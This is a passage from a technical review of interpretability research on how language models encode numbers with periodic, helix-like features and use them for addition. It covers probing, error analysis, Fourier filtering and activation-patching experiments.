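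score(i) = (W_out·s(i)) · (W_in·x)

Here x is the embedding and s(i) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of i at many frequencies. Training adjusts only the matrices W_in and W_out. Because s(i) is computed from a formula, the probe can score any integer. It predicts the integer with the highest score.

The researchers divided the numbers into 20 parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other 19. The probe was almost perfectly accurate in nearly all the models, which had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its only errors were on 0, 4, 977 and 999. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, so the probe cannot find a pattern in arbitrary vectors.

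Kadlčík and colleagues found that the sinusoidal probe did better than probes based on a straight line, an exponential curve or binary digits, but they did not try a probe based on decimal digits. Since decimal digits are periodic, the sinusoidal probe might also do well on a model that stored each digit separately.

OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings hardly resembled waves and the sinusoidal probe performed poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model can therefore do accurate arithmetic without clear waves in its input embeddings. Later layers might still construct waves, which a probe of the embeddings would miss.

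Štefánik and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to the residual stream at every layer. They collected word problems, dates, diagnostic codes and recipes, replaced the numbers in them with random ones, and kept 100 numbers out of training. Across six models, accuracy was above 90% in most cases and fell to 70% or below in only three. Most of the weaker results came from the first or last layer. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained only on arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to text. Some of what a probe learns can therefore be specific to the prompts it was trained on.

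One probe can also work on many layers. The researchers trained a probe on all layers except one, then tested it on the omitted layer. In the intermediate layers of three models, it read 95% to 100% of numbers correctly. They call such probes universal only within a model. The probe design and dominant frequencies are the same across models, but each model needs its own learned matrices.

Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover the earlier tokens of multi-token numbers from the vector at the last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, they identified the immediately preceding token 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the token five positions back.

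The measurements in Kadlčík et al. and Zhu et al. do not conflict, although Kadlčík et al. present their result as contradicting Zhu et al.'s view that models encode numbers linearly. A line can give a number's approximate size while circles supply the precision, as in the generalized helix. Levy and Geva's probes read one circle at a time, and the sinusoidal probe pools evidence from many frequencies. The probes do not settle whether the longer circles hold separate digits or a continuous position, because both would produce high accuracy.

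### What wrong answers can reveal

Researchers can study a model's errors without access to its internal vectors, so errors are the only evidence of this kind for closed models. Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one.

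When asked which of two numbers was larger, the model was right 94% of the time if only the units digit differed, 97% if only the tens digit differed and 92% if only the hundreds digit differed. If the model compared positions on a line, it should do best on pairs that differ in the hundreds, because they are the farthest apart, but it did worst on them.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier models on sums of two numbers up to 260. With four worked examples in the prompt, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. Without examples, the share was 87% for PaLM-2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About 10% of random errors would be multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many errors each model made, so the 100% figure could rest on very few. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since Kadlčík and colleagues measured an error rate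 of 0.00% for Phi 4 on sums of two numbers below 500.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the closed models also use Fourier features, based on their errors by multiples of ten. But these errors would fit a model that stores digits just as well as one that represents numbers on circles. A person who adds 27 and 35 in columns and forgets the carry gets 52, which is 10 too low.

Language models seem to make carry errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, describe work by Wen and colleagues on sums of ten-digit numbers, where a wrong digit was typically off by one. These errors were most common where the digits to the right only just produced a carry or fell just short of producing one. Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested whether the same explanation holds for multiplication by giving five small open models 16,991 problems, ranging from single-digit numbers to three-digit numbers times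 four-digit numbers. For Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, the carry explanation predicted the error rates worse than a constant rate would.

Errors in the tens digit followed a different pattern. Qwen3.5-2B got this digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one (both even or both odd). A wrong digit chosen at random would match in parity four times out of nine, or 44.4%.

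| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, which is consistent with periodic representations. The connection is indirect, however, because the parity of a tens digit depends on the number's remainder when divided by 20, not 2. For example, 27 and 37 are both odd, but their tens digits have different parities. A period-2 feature of the whole product would therefore preserve parity only in the units digit. Qwen writes each digit as a separate token, so it might have a period-2 feature for the tens digit alone, but Bolton and colleagues leave tests of the model's internal representations to future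 work.

The results for Llama also weaken the evidence for a link between errors and representations. Fu and colleagues could tell from Llama-3.2-3B's embeddings whether a number was odd or even with perfect accuracy, but the model's wrong tens digits had the right parity no more often than chance. Llama may be too inaccurate at multiplication for a pattern to emerge. Even in Qwen3.5-2B, the pattern does not hold for every column. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of wrong digits were off by one, which again looks like a carry problem.

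A more direct test is whether a model makes more mistakes with numbers that a probe misreads. In OLMo 2 13B, 41% of the wrong sums that Kadlčík and colleagues collected involved such a number. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share was 4.6% in addition and 0.4% in subtraction. Interpreting these shares requires knowing how common the misread numbers were in the problems. The addition problems used numbers from 1 to 499, and 4 is the only misread number in that range. It appears in about 0.4% of the possible pairs, so it was heavily overrepresented among the errors. In subtraction, about 0.6% of the possible pairs contain a misread number, so misread numbers were not overrepresented there.

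Errors can also arise late in the computation. When Llama 3.2 3B gave a wrong answer, Štefánik and colleagues used their probes to look for the right one inside the model. The probes found it in 57% of subtraction errors, 26% of multiplication errors and 94% of division errors. In these cases, the wrong output reflects what later layers did to the answer, so it is a poor guide to how the model represented the original numbers.

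### Why a peak is not enough

The presence of the same peaks in language models and in plain word counts raises the question of what a peak implies about individual numbers. Fu and colleagues answer it with a theorem. Take the numbers 0 to N−1, with a period T that divides N, and group them by their remainder r on division by T. Let e(n) be the vector of the number n, μ_r the average vector of group r, and μ the average of all the vectors. Two matrices describe how the vectors spread out:

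S_B = (1/T) · Σ (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ, with the sum over all groups r

S_W = (1/N) · Σ (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ, with the sum over all numbers n, where r is the remainder of n

S_B, the between-class scatter, measures how far the group averages lie from the overall average. S_W, the within-class scatter, measures how far individual numbers lie from their own group's average. For T = 10, S_B is large if numbers ending in 7 differ on average from numbers ending in 2, and S_W is large if numbers ending in 7 differ greatly among themselves.

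The spectrum determines the total size of the between-class scatter. If Φ_T is the combined power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T−1)/T, then

trace(S_B) = Φ_T / N

where the trace adds up the scatter over all coordinates. The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can predict n mod T better than chance.
- For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are vectors with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

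Power at period T is thus necessary for reading the remainder, but no amount of it is sufficient. The claim that it is necessary needs a small qualification, because the proof relies on all the groups having the same average. Equal averages keep a trained logistic regression at chance, but another linear rule can still do better. For instance, suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 lie at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, but a cut at zero sorts four of the six numbers correctly.

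Fu and colleagues prove the second part by placing each number on a line at A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋, where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10, this is the ordinary number line. Numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 are on average one higher than those that end in 6, so S_B is not zero, and stretching the line makes Φ_10 arbitrarily large. But a linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals and assign one digit to each. Every long interval contains all ten last digits almost equally often, so the accuracy cannot exceed 10.9%.

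The ordinary number line has no peak at period 10, since its power changes smoothly with frequency. A single coordinate equal to cos(2πn/10) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5 does have one. Over 1,000 numbers, the wave has a power of 250 at period 10 and the noise contributes about 25 at every frequency, so the peak is about eleven times as high as its surroundings. Yet the last digit moves the coordinate by at most 1 in either direction, far less than the noise does, so the best classifier identifies the digit correctly only about 12% of the time. The Fourier transform averages out the noise over all 1,000 numbers, whereas a probe has to classify each number separately.

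In a real model the vectors have many coordinates, and a probe can look for a direction with little noise. For a direction v, the relevant quantity is the ratio

(vᵀ·S_B·v) / (vᵀ·S_W·v)

which compares the spread of the group averages along v with the spread inside the groups. The spectrum does not determine this ratio, because it adds up the power over all coordinates and discards their directions.

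### The LSTM comparison

Fu and colleagues then trained three language models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a transformer with about 300 million parameters. The other two were recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. Gated DeltaNet, the newer design, was similar in size to the transformer, and the LSTM was somewhat smaller. They trained probes to predict n mod T from the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, holding out some of the numbers for testing.

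They report the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 means chance-level accuracy, and a κ of 1, or 100%, means perfect accuracy. This makes scores comparable across periods, since guessing is right half the time for T = 2 but a tenth of the time for T = 10.

| Source of the number vectors | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | κ at T = 2 | κ at T = 10 | Accuracy at T = 10 |
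|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96% | 85% | 86.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95% | 78% | 80.2% |
| LSTM | yes | chance | chance | about 10% |
| Counts of each number in the text | yes | chance | chance | about 10% |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundred times smaller. Most of the variation in its number representations lay in a few directions and obscured the periodic signal. A researcher who looked only at the spectra would have ranked the LSTM above the transformer. Fu and colleagues also varied the training text, optimizer and tokenizer, and found that all three affect whether the remainders become readable.

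They criticise Zhou and colleagues, and Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, for inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism is fair for the spectra alone, but both groups also removed frequencies from their models and measured how much worse the models performed, which is a separate kind of evidence.

Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The probes succeeded on all eight, unlike on the LSTM, with κ of at least 98.4% for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. The table gives κ in percent for five of the eight. Negative values are slightly worse than chance.

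| Model | Parameters | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 3 | mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

Probes can also recover the decimal remainders when a number is split into several tokens. Fu and colleagues probed the vector at the last token in the middle layers of seven of these models, using numbers up to 999,999. They obtained a κ of at least 97.7% for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and at least 96.3% for remainders modulo 100.

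A linear probe can recover a number's remainder on division by 3 almost perfectly from Llama-3-8B's embeddings, and DeepSeek-V3's embeddings also give most of the remainders on division by 7. The probe could not get these remainders from circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, or from a list of decimal digits, because neither 3 nor 7 shares a factor with 10. The embeddings must therefore contain periodic structure that the four-period helix formula leaves out.

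## Interventions that remove or replace the periodic components

A probe can find information that the model never uses. For instance, a probe can read a number's remainder on division by 3 from Llama-3-8B's embeddings, but the model may not use that remainder in its arithmetic. To test what a model uses, researchers change its internal vectors while it runs and see how its answers change. Zhou and colleagues removed periodic components from the scores that a model's layers give to possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced an input number's vector with one computed from the helix formula.

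### How waves single out an answer

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on 27,400 sums of two numbers up to 260. The sums were phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". The limit of 260 ensured that every answer was a single token, because GPT-2-XL's single-token numbers end at 520. After fine-tuning, the model answered 99.74% of the test problems correctly.

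Multiplying an attention or MLP output by the model's final matrix gives the amount that the output adds directly to the logit of each number from 0 to 520. A Fourier transform over the numbers can split these 521 values into waves, where wave k has a period of 520/k. Zhou and colleagues call the waves from k = 50 upwards high-frequency. These have periods of 10.4 or less, including 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. The low-frequency waves have longer periods, up to 520.

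For 15 + 93, the period-2 wave favours even numbers. The period-5 wave favours numbers that leave a remainder of 3 on division by 5, such as 98, 103, 108 and 113. Only numbers ending in 8 satisfy both conditions. The waves with longer periods favour numbers near the answer, which separates 108 from 98, 118 and the other numbers ending in 8. The sum of the five strongest waves in the model's final logits was highest at 108.

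An idealised version with four equally strong waves, all with a peak exactly at 108, shows what each wave contributes:

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 520 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 109 | −1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 1.000 | 1.118 |
| 110 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 113 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 3.993 |
| 208 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.355 | 3.355 |

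The short-period waves clearly separate 108 from 109 and 110 but give 118 and 208 the maximum score. The period-520 wave gives 208 a much lower score but barely distinguishes 118 from 108. A real model therefore needs stronger long-period waves, or several with different periods.

The long-period waves only need to be approximately accurate. Once the short-period waves have limited the candidates to numbers ending in 8, a long-period peak anywhere between 103 and 113 is closest to 108. Zhou and colleagues also tested single waves by removing all the others from every attention and MLP output. With only the period-2 wave left, the model's answer had the correct parity 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave left, more than 96% of the answers were wrong, but the wrong answers clustered around the correct one.

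### Filtering frequencies out of GPT-2-XL

To remove a set of waves from an attention or MLP output x, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with the closest vector y that adds none of those waves to the logits:

minimise ‖x − y‖², subject to B·F·W·y = 0

W is the part of the final matrix that produces the logits of the numbers 0 to 520, so W·y contains the logits that y adds. F is the Fourier transform written as a matrix, and B selects the waves to remove. All the vectors that satisfy the condition form a subspace, and the closest one to x is its projection onto that subspace:

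y = N·Nᵀ·x

The columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The projection deletes the part of x that would produce the unwanted waves and keeps the rest. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies in this way, and a high-pass filter removes the low ones. Both keep the constant part of the logits, since adding the same amount to every number's logit doesn't change the answer.

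The researchers applied the filters to the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or both, and measured the accuracy of the fine-tuned model:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High-frequency | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the MLPs' low frequencies caused errors that were multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still correct but the size of the answer was wrong. Removing attention's high frequencies caused only errors smaller than 6, so the size was approximately correct but the last digit was often wrong. The type of error is stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because general damage to the model would probably not preserve the last digit in one case and the approximate size in the other.

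Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the answer's size, while attention mainly determines remainders. The last column of the table complicates this division. Removing the high frequencies lowers accuracy by 21.4 percentage points in attention alone and 1.6 points in the MLPs alone, but by 72.7 points in both together. The MLPs must therefore contribute a good deal of information about remainders, which becomes essential when attention's contribution is missing. Attention also has some information about size. Accuracy is 35.9% when the low frequencies are removed from the MLPs alone, and falls to 5.9% when they are removed from attention too. For comparison, choosing at random among the roughly 52 numbers with the correct last digit would give the right answer about 2% of the time.

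The filters could also do unintended damage. GPT-2-XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and the low-pass filter removes more than 400 of them from every output it changes. Zhou and colleagues don't compare this with removing the same number of random directions. Applying the filter to the MLP outputs alone lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points, which partly makes up for the missing comparison by showing that removing so many directions does not always do much harm.

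The filters also leave some periodic information in place because they act only on directions that directly affect the number logits. An early layer can still pass a remainder to later layers in other directions. The experiment shows that the model's answers depend on waves in the logits, but it does not test whether the model represents the input numbers 15 and 93 as circles. It also covers only a model fine-tuned on addition. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in the attention and MLP outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2, which were given only a few worked examples in the prompt, but did not report filtering results for them.

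### Replacing a number's vector with a fitted helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the input numbers in models without extra training. They gave each model all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, each after a short instruction such as "Output ONLY a number." GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three made more mistakes with larger numbers.

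The researchers fitted the helix separately at each layer, using the vectors at the token for the first number, a. They first used principal component analysis to reduce these vectors to 100 coordinates. This should lose almost nothing, because each layer has only 100 different vectors at that token. The models process text from left to right, so the vector at a can't depend on the second number. The researchers then used linear regression to find the matrix C for which C·B(a) came closest to the 100 coordinates of each number, and converted the result back to the full size of the residual stream.

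They tested the fit with activation patching. Suppose the "clean" prompt is 27 + 35 and the "corrupted" prompt is 41 + 35. The model runs on the corrupted prompt, but at one layer the researchers replace the vector at 41 with the vector for 27. If the new vector contains what the model needs, the logit of 62 should rise. The measure is

logit difference = logit of 62 with the replacement − logit of 62 without it

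The researchers averaged this over 100 pairs of prompts, using only problems that the model could solve. They compared five replacements for the vector at 41:

- the real vector for 27, which shows how large the effect can be
- the helix formula with a = 27
- the same formula without its linear term, called the circular fit
- a polynomial in a with as many terms as the helix
- the real vector for 27, reduced to as many principal components as the helix has terms

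With all four periods, the helix and the polynomial have nine terms each, and the last replacement keeps nine principal components. Principal components are a demanding comparison because they give the smallest possible squared error of any nine-dimensional approximation, so the helix can't be closer to the real vectors overall. If the helix still has a larger effect on the answer, it must preserve more of what matters for addition.

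In GPT-J, the real vector raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34. If all other logits stay the same, this multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 4,200. The helix reached 7.21, or 86% of the real vector's effect. The circular fit reached 6.83, principal components 6.13 and the polynomial 3.09. The fitted curves worked much better after the first layer than on the embeddings. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the helix and the circular fit also did better than principal components and polynomials in most comparisons.

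Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded from the small gap between the helix and the circular fit that addition relies mainly on the Fourier features. But the linear component may matter more than the gap suggests, because it overlaps with the period-100 circle. For a from 0 to 99, the correlation between a and the sine of 2πa/100 is −0.78, so the sine can account for much of the linear component when the circular fit leaves it out.

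The experiment also somewhat supports the period of 100, which had weaker evidence in the spectrum than 2, 5 and 10. The researchers repeated the fits with fewer periods and chose the combination with the largest average effect. In Pythia-6.9B, the best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100. They tested only the helix's four periods, so the result doesn't show that 100 works better than, say, 90 or 120.

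### Checks on the fit

A formula with nine terms might fit 100 vectors fairly well by accident. To rule this out, Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the formula for 27 had to match the vector of another number. The shuffled helix had no meaningful effect on GPT-J's answers, so the success of the original fit depends on the order of the numbers and not just on the formula's flexibility.

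Another check fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and used the other 20% for patching. The helix still did better than principal components, even though its replacement vectors came from the formula alone, while the principal-component replacement started from each number's real vector. The results also held for the second number in the sum.

The researchers then removed only the helix's directions from the vectors at a. This harmed GPT-J's performance about as much as removing the entire vector, although the helix takes up at most nine of 4,096 dimensions. Addition therefore depends on the space that contains the helix, and the patching results show that the helix is enough to recover most of the effect of a number's vector.

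Removing the components gives weaker evidence of the shape within that space. The helix describes much of the variation between numbers, so removing its directions would probably do just as much harm if the model used positions along them as a lookup table and ignored the angles. The test with held-out numbers is better evidence for the helical shape, because a table of arbitrary positions could not predict where a held-out number belongs.

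Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether a line alone would be precise enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, using 50 principal components, and it explained 99.7% of the variance. They then added the positions of two numbers on the line and took the number closest to the result as the answer. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Even small deviations from a line are enough to confuse neighbouring numbers, which might explain why a model would use circles as well.

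Even with these checks, the patching measure records only how far the logit of 62 rises, not whether 62 becomes the model's answer. A replacement that raised the logits of 52 and 72 as well would get the same score. Numbers ten apart have the same position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so the period-100 circle and the line have to separate them. The logit difference doesn't measure how well they do this.

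### Subtraction, division and other tasks

If the helix captured all of GPT-J's information about a number, it should work equally well for other tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted helices with all four periods for five more tasks, each with one varying number a. The table gives each replacement's largest logit difference across layers, and the last column compares the helix with the real vector.

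| Task | Real vector | Principal components | Helix | Circular fit | Polynomial | Helix as share of real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 86% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 95% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 66% |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 113% |
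| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 68% |

The helix works best for addition and subtraction. For division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x − a = 0, principal components have a larger effect than the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that GPT-J's number vectors may contain other structure that these tasks use but the helix leaves out.

Integer division by 5 depends mainly on a number's size, since all the numbers from 25 to 29 give the answer 5. This may be why a polynomial, which varies smoothly with size, does as well as the helix. The equation is more surprising, because its answer is *a*. A model only has to copy that number from the prompt, and it might do this using information that identifies the token and has nothing to do with arithmetic.

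Part of the difference in multiplication could come from testing only even numbers, which was done so that the answers would be whole numbers. The helix's parity term is then constant and only seven of its nine terms vary, while the comparison still uses nine principal components. For the task *a* mod 2, the effects are so small that the differences between replacements may be noise. The helix and the circular fit even have larger effects than the real vector, which would be hard to explain if each replacement only preserved or lost information.

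### Later tests on Llama 3.1 8B

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix described the input numbers well in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama, but described the sum less well in Llama than in the other two. They suspected that Llama also uses other methods of addition. Feucht and colleagues later intervened on the sum in the same Llama model.

One experiment used a trained search procedure, with no assumption of periodicity, to find a small subspace of the activation vector that determines the answer. Copying the contents of this subspace from one prompt into another also transfers the answer. For addition, 16 dimensions after layer 18 were enough to do this in 96.6% of the test pairs. This transfer rate is a stricter measure than a logit difference because the model has to output the transferred answer.

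Feucht and colleagues then compared this subspace with the directions of their Fourier probes for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The two overlapped considerably, although the search for the subspace had not used any information about periods. The six features need only 11 dimensions, two for each of the five circles and one for parity (period 2), so the subspace has more than enough dimensions to hold them.

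To test the circles directly, the researchers moved the sum to a new position on each one. For a target number n′ and a period T, they set the two probe coordinates to

α·r·cos(2πn′/T) and α·r·sin(2πn′/T)

Here r is the circle's radius in the model's original vector, and α is a scaling factor. With α = 1, the sum would move along a circle of the original size.

The researchers applied this intervention to addition and to questions about months, weekdays and hours, which Llama appears to answer by first adding ordinary numbers. For example, "What is four months after March?" corresponds to 3 + 4 = 7, or July, so changing the model's representation of the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer to June. On average, the model's probability shifted to the intended answers in all four tasks, although the researchers had trained the probes only on addition. This makes it unlikely that the probes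 had merely found a correlation in the addition prompts.

But the intervention needed α = 10, which makes the circles ten times as large as the model's own. It worked for most targets with "Seven months after January" but largely failed with "Three months after January". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the Fourier features at this layer may not fully override the computation in later layers.

In the helix experiment, a vector from the helix formula contains no other information about the number, so nothing in it conflicts with the helix. By contrast, moving a sum along its circles leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including anything else that indicates the original sum, and later layers can still access the original numbers. The large scaling factor is therefore compatible with a model that uses circles, but it is evidence that something besides these circles also matters.

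Feucht and colleagues switched off 28 neurons that write to the circles, which reduced Llama's addition accuracy from 94.6% to 24.1%. When they switched off only two neurons that track parity, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. GPT-2-XL made similar small errors without the high-frequency components of attention.

### What the interventions cannot distinguish

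When an intervention changes an answer, the changed part of the vector may hold something other than what the researchers were looking for. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes an experiment that looked for the carry from the units to the tens column in addition. The experiment found a part of the internal vector that seemed to hold the carry but probably held the tens digit of the answer. The two always changed together in the test's pairs of prompts. For instance, replacing 57 + 66 with 52 + 66 removes the carry and also changes the tens digit of the answer from 2 to 1.

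Replacing 41 with 27 in the helix changes the number's position on the circles of period 5, 10 and 100, but it also changes both digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with a polynomial and principal components, but not with a formula that has a separate circle for each digit. Such a formula would place the numbers in much the same way, except that it would have ten steps where the period-100 circle has a continuous arc. The patching results therefore favour periodic representations over smooth curves, but don't show whether the circles represent the whole number or its separate digits.

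Changing only the tens circle or only the period-100 circle could test whether the model uses a continuous angle or ten separate positions. For example, an experiment could move the period-100 angle for 27 forward by 18 degrees, or five steps, without changing the shorter circles. If the model uses a continuous angle, its output should still favor 27, but less strongly, with some support for 37. If it uses ten separate positions, the result should depend on whether the shift crosses the boundary between two digits.

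The choice of models also limits the conclusions. GPT-2-XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and all are far smaller than current frontier models. Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may not exist outside Llama 3.1 8B. Fu and colleagues found that even networks trained from scratch on the same single-token sums can learn different representations, depending on the optimizer. OLMo 2 32B would be a useful model to test because it adds accurately although its number embeddings show no clear waves. If removing periodic components from its later layers did little harm, that would clearly show that a model can add accurately by another method.

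All these experiments used single-token numbers. With longer numbers, the model also has to pass carries from one token to the next, which a single helix doesn't address. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies carrying through models' errors. If a model adds the digits in a column correctly but writes a digit that is one too low, it has presumably lost a carry, and if the digit is one too high, it has presumably added a carry that wasn't there. The internal vectors for these errors lie close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits, while those for other errors are more scattered. A causal account of longer sums would therefore have to include carries as well as digits, and neither the frequency filters nor the fitted helices test for carries.

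## Tracing how the sum is computed, part by part

The helix experiments changed a number's vector before the model had added anything, so they don't show which attention heads and MLPs turn the helices of 27 and 35 into a prediction of 62 at the equals sign. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this computation in GPT-J, which they chose because its MLPs lack the gates of Llama 3.1's and are easier to interpret.

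"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that GPT-J adds in four steps. The model first represents a and b on helices at their own tokens. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of a+b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the helix of the sum by fitting the nine-term formula to the vector at the last token, with a+b in place of a, and patching the fitted vectors into the model. At some layers this worked better than 27 principal components. They consider this compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm, since the Clock would produce this helix. But any method that stores its answer in the model's usual number format would produce the same helix, even a lookup table, so evidence for the Clock has to come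 from the components that build the helix.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a component's output changes the answer in two ways. The output of MLP 18, for example, enters the residual stream, where the final matrix converts it into logits. MLP 19 and all later components also use it as input. Activation patching measures the two together:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

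A variant called path patching isolates a component's direct effect by changing only its contribution to the final logits and keeping the outputs of all later components fixed. If patching an MLP raises the correct logit by 2 in total but only by 0.5 directly, three quarters of its effect passes through later components. Such an MLP mostly prepares information for other parts of the model, while an MLP with a mostly direct effect writes the answer.

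### Heads and MLPs in GPT-J

GPT-J has 448 attention heads. Patching only 17 of them at the last token had 80% of the effect of patching all 448, and Kantamneni and Tegmark settled on 20 heads, which had 83.9%. They then gave every head two scores:

score for carrying a and b = (1 − direct/total) · E(a, b) / E(a, b, a+b)

score for writing the sum = (direct/total) · E(a+b) / E(a, b, a+b)

E(a, b) is the effect that remains when the fitted helices of a and b replace the head's real output, and the other terms are defined the same way. A head scores high on the first line if later components use its output and the helices of a and b are enough to describe that output. Heads without a clear role count as mixed. The table combines the 20 heads with the 11 MLPs that Kantamneni and Tegmark had to patch to get 95% of the effect of patching all 28 MLPs.

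| Components | Layers | Main input | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 heads | 9–14, with one each in 16 and 18 | tokens of a and b | helices of a and b, for later MLPs |
| 4 mixed heads | 15–18 | tokens of a and b, last token | helices of a, b and a+b, for later MLPs |
| 4 MLPs | 14, 16, 17, 18 | helices of a and b | helix of a+b |
| 7 MLPs | 19–23, 26, 27 | helix of a+b | logits |
| 5 heads | 24–26, with one in 19 | last token | helix of a+b, for the logits |

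To test the roles, the researchers restricted each head to its assigned role. Heads that carry a and b could output only the helices for those two numbers, and heads that write the sum could affect only the logits. When the researchers exempted four heads with mixed roles, the 20 heads kept almost 80% of their effect. With no exemptions, the heads still kept 70%, so the categories fit fairly well.

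From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the helix of a+b accounts for a growing share of each MLP's effect, and most of that effect is indirect. From MLP 19 onwards, the helix describes the MLPs' outputs less well, and more of their effect on the logits is direct. Of the attention heads, only the four mixed ones could be helping to create the sum, so Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the MLPs do most of the adding.

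### What the neurons respond to

GPT-J's MLPs contain 458,752 neurons, too many to patch one by one at the last token. The researchers used attribution patching, which estimates each neuron's effect from gradients. They kept the 4,587 most important neurons, 1% of the total, and fixed the others at their average values. The model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly.

A neuron's preactivation is the value it computes before the non-linear function. For each of the 4,587 neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the preactivation with

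N(a, b) = Σ c_t·t + Σ c_{t,T}·cos(2π(t − d_{t,T})/T)

where t stands for a, b and a+b in turn, and T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, which must describe its response to 10,000 addition problems. When the fitted values replaced the real preactivations, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. The fit was generally better for neurons with larger effects.

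The fits also support the division at layer 19. Waves in a and b make up most of the fitted preactivations in MLPs 14 to 18, and waves in a+b make up most of them in later MLPs. This evidence concerns the MLPs' inputs, whereas the earlier measurements concerned their outputs.

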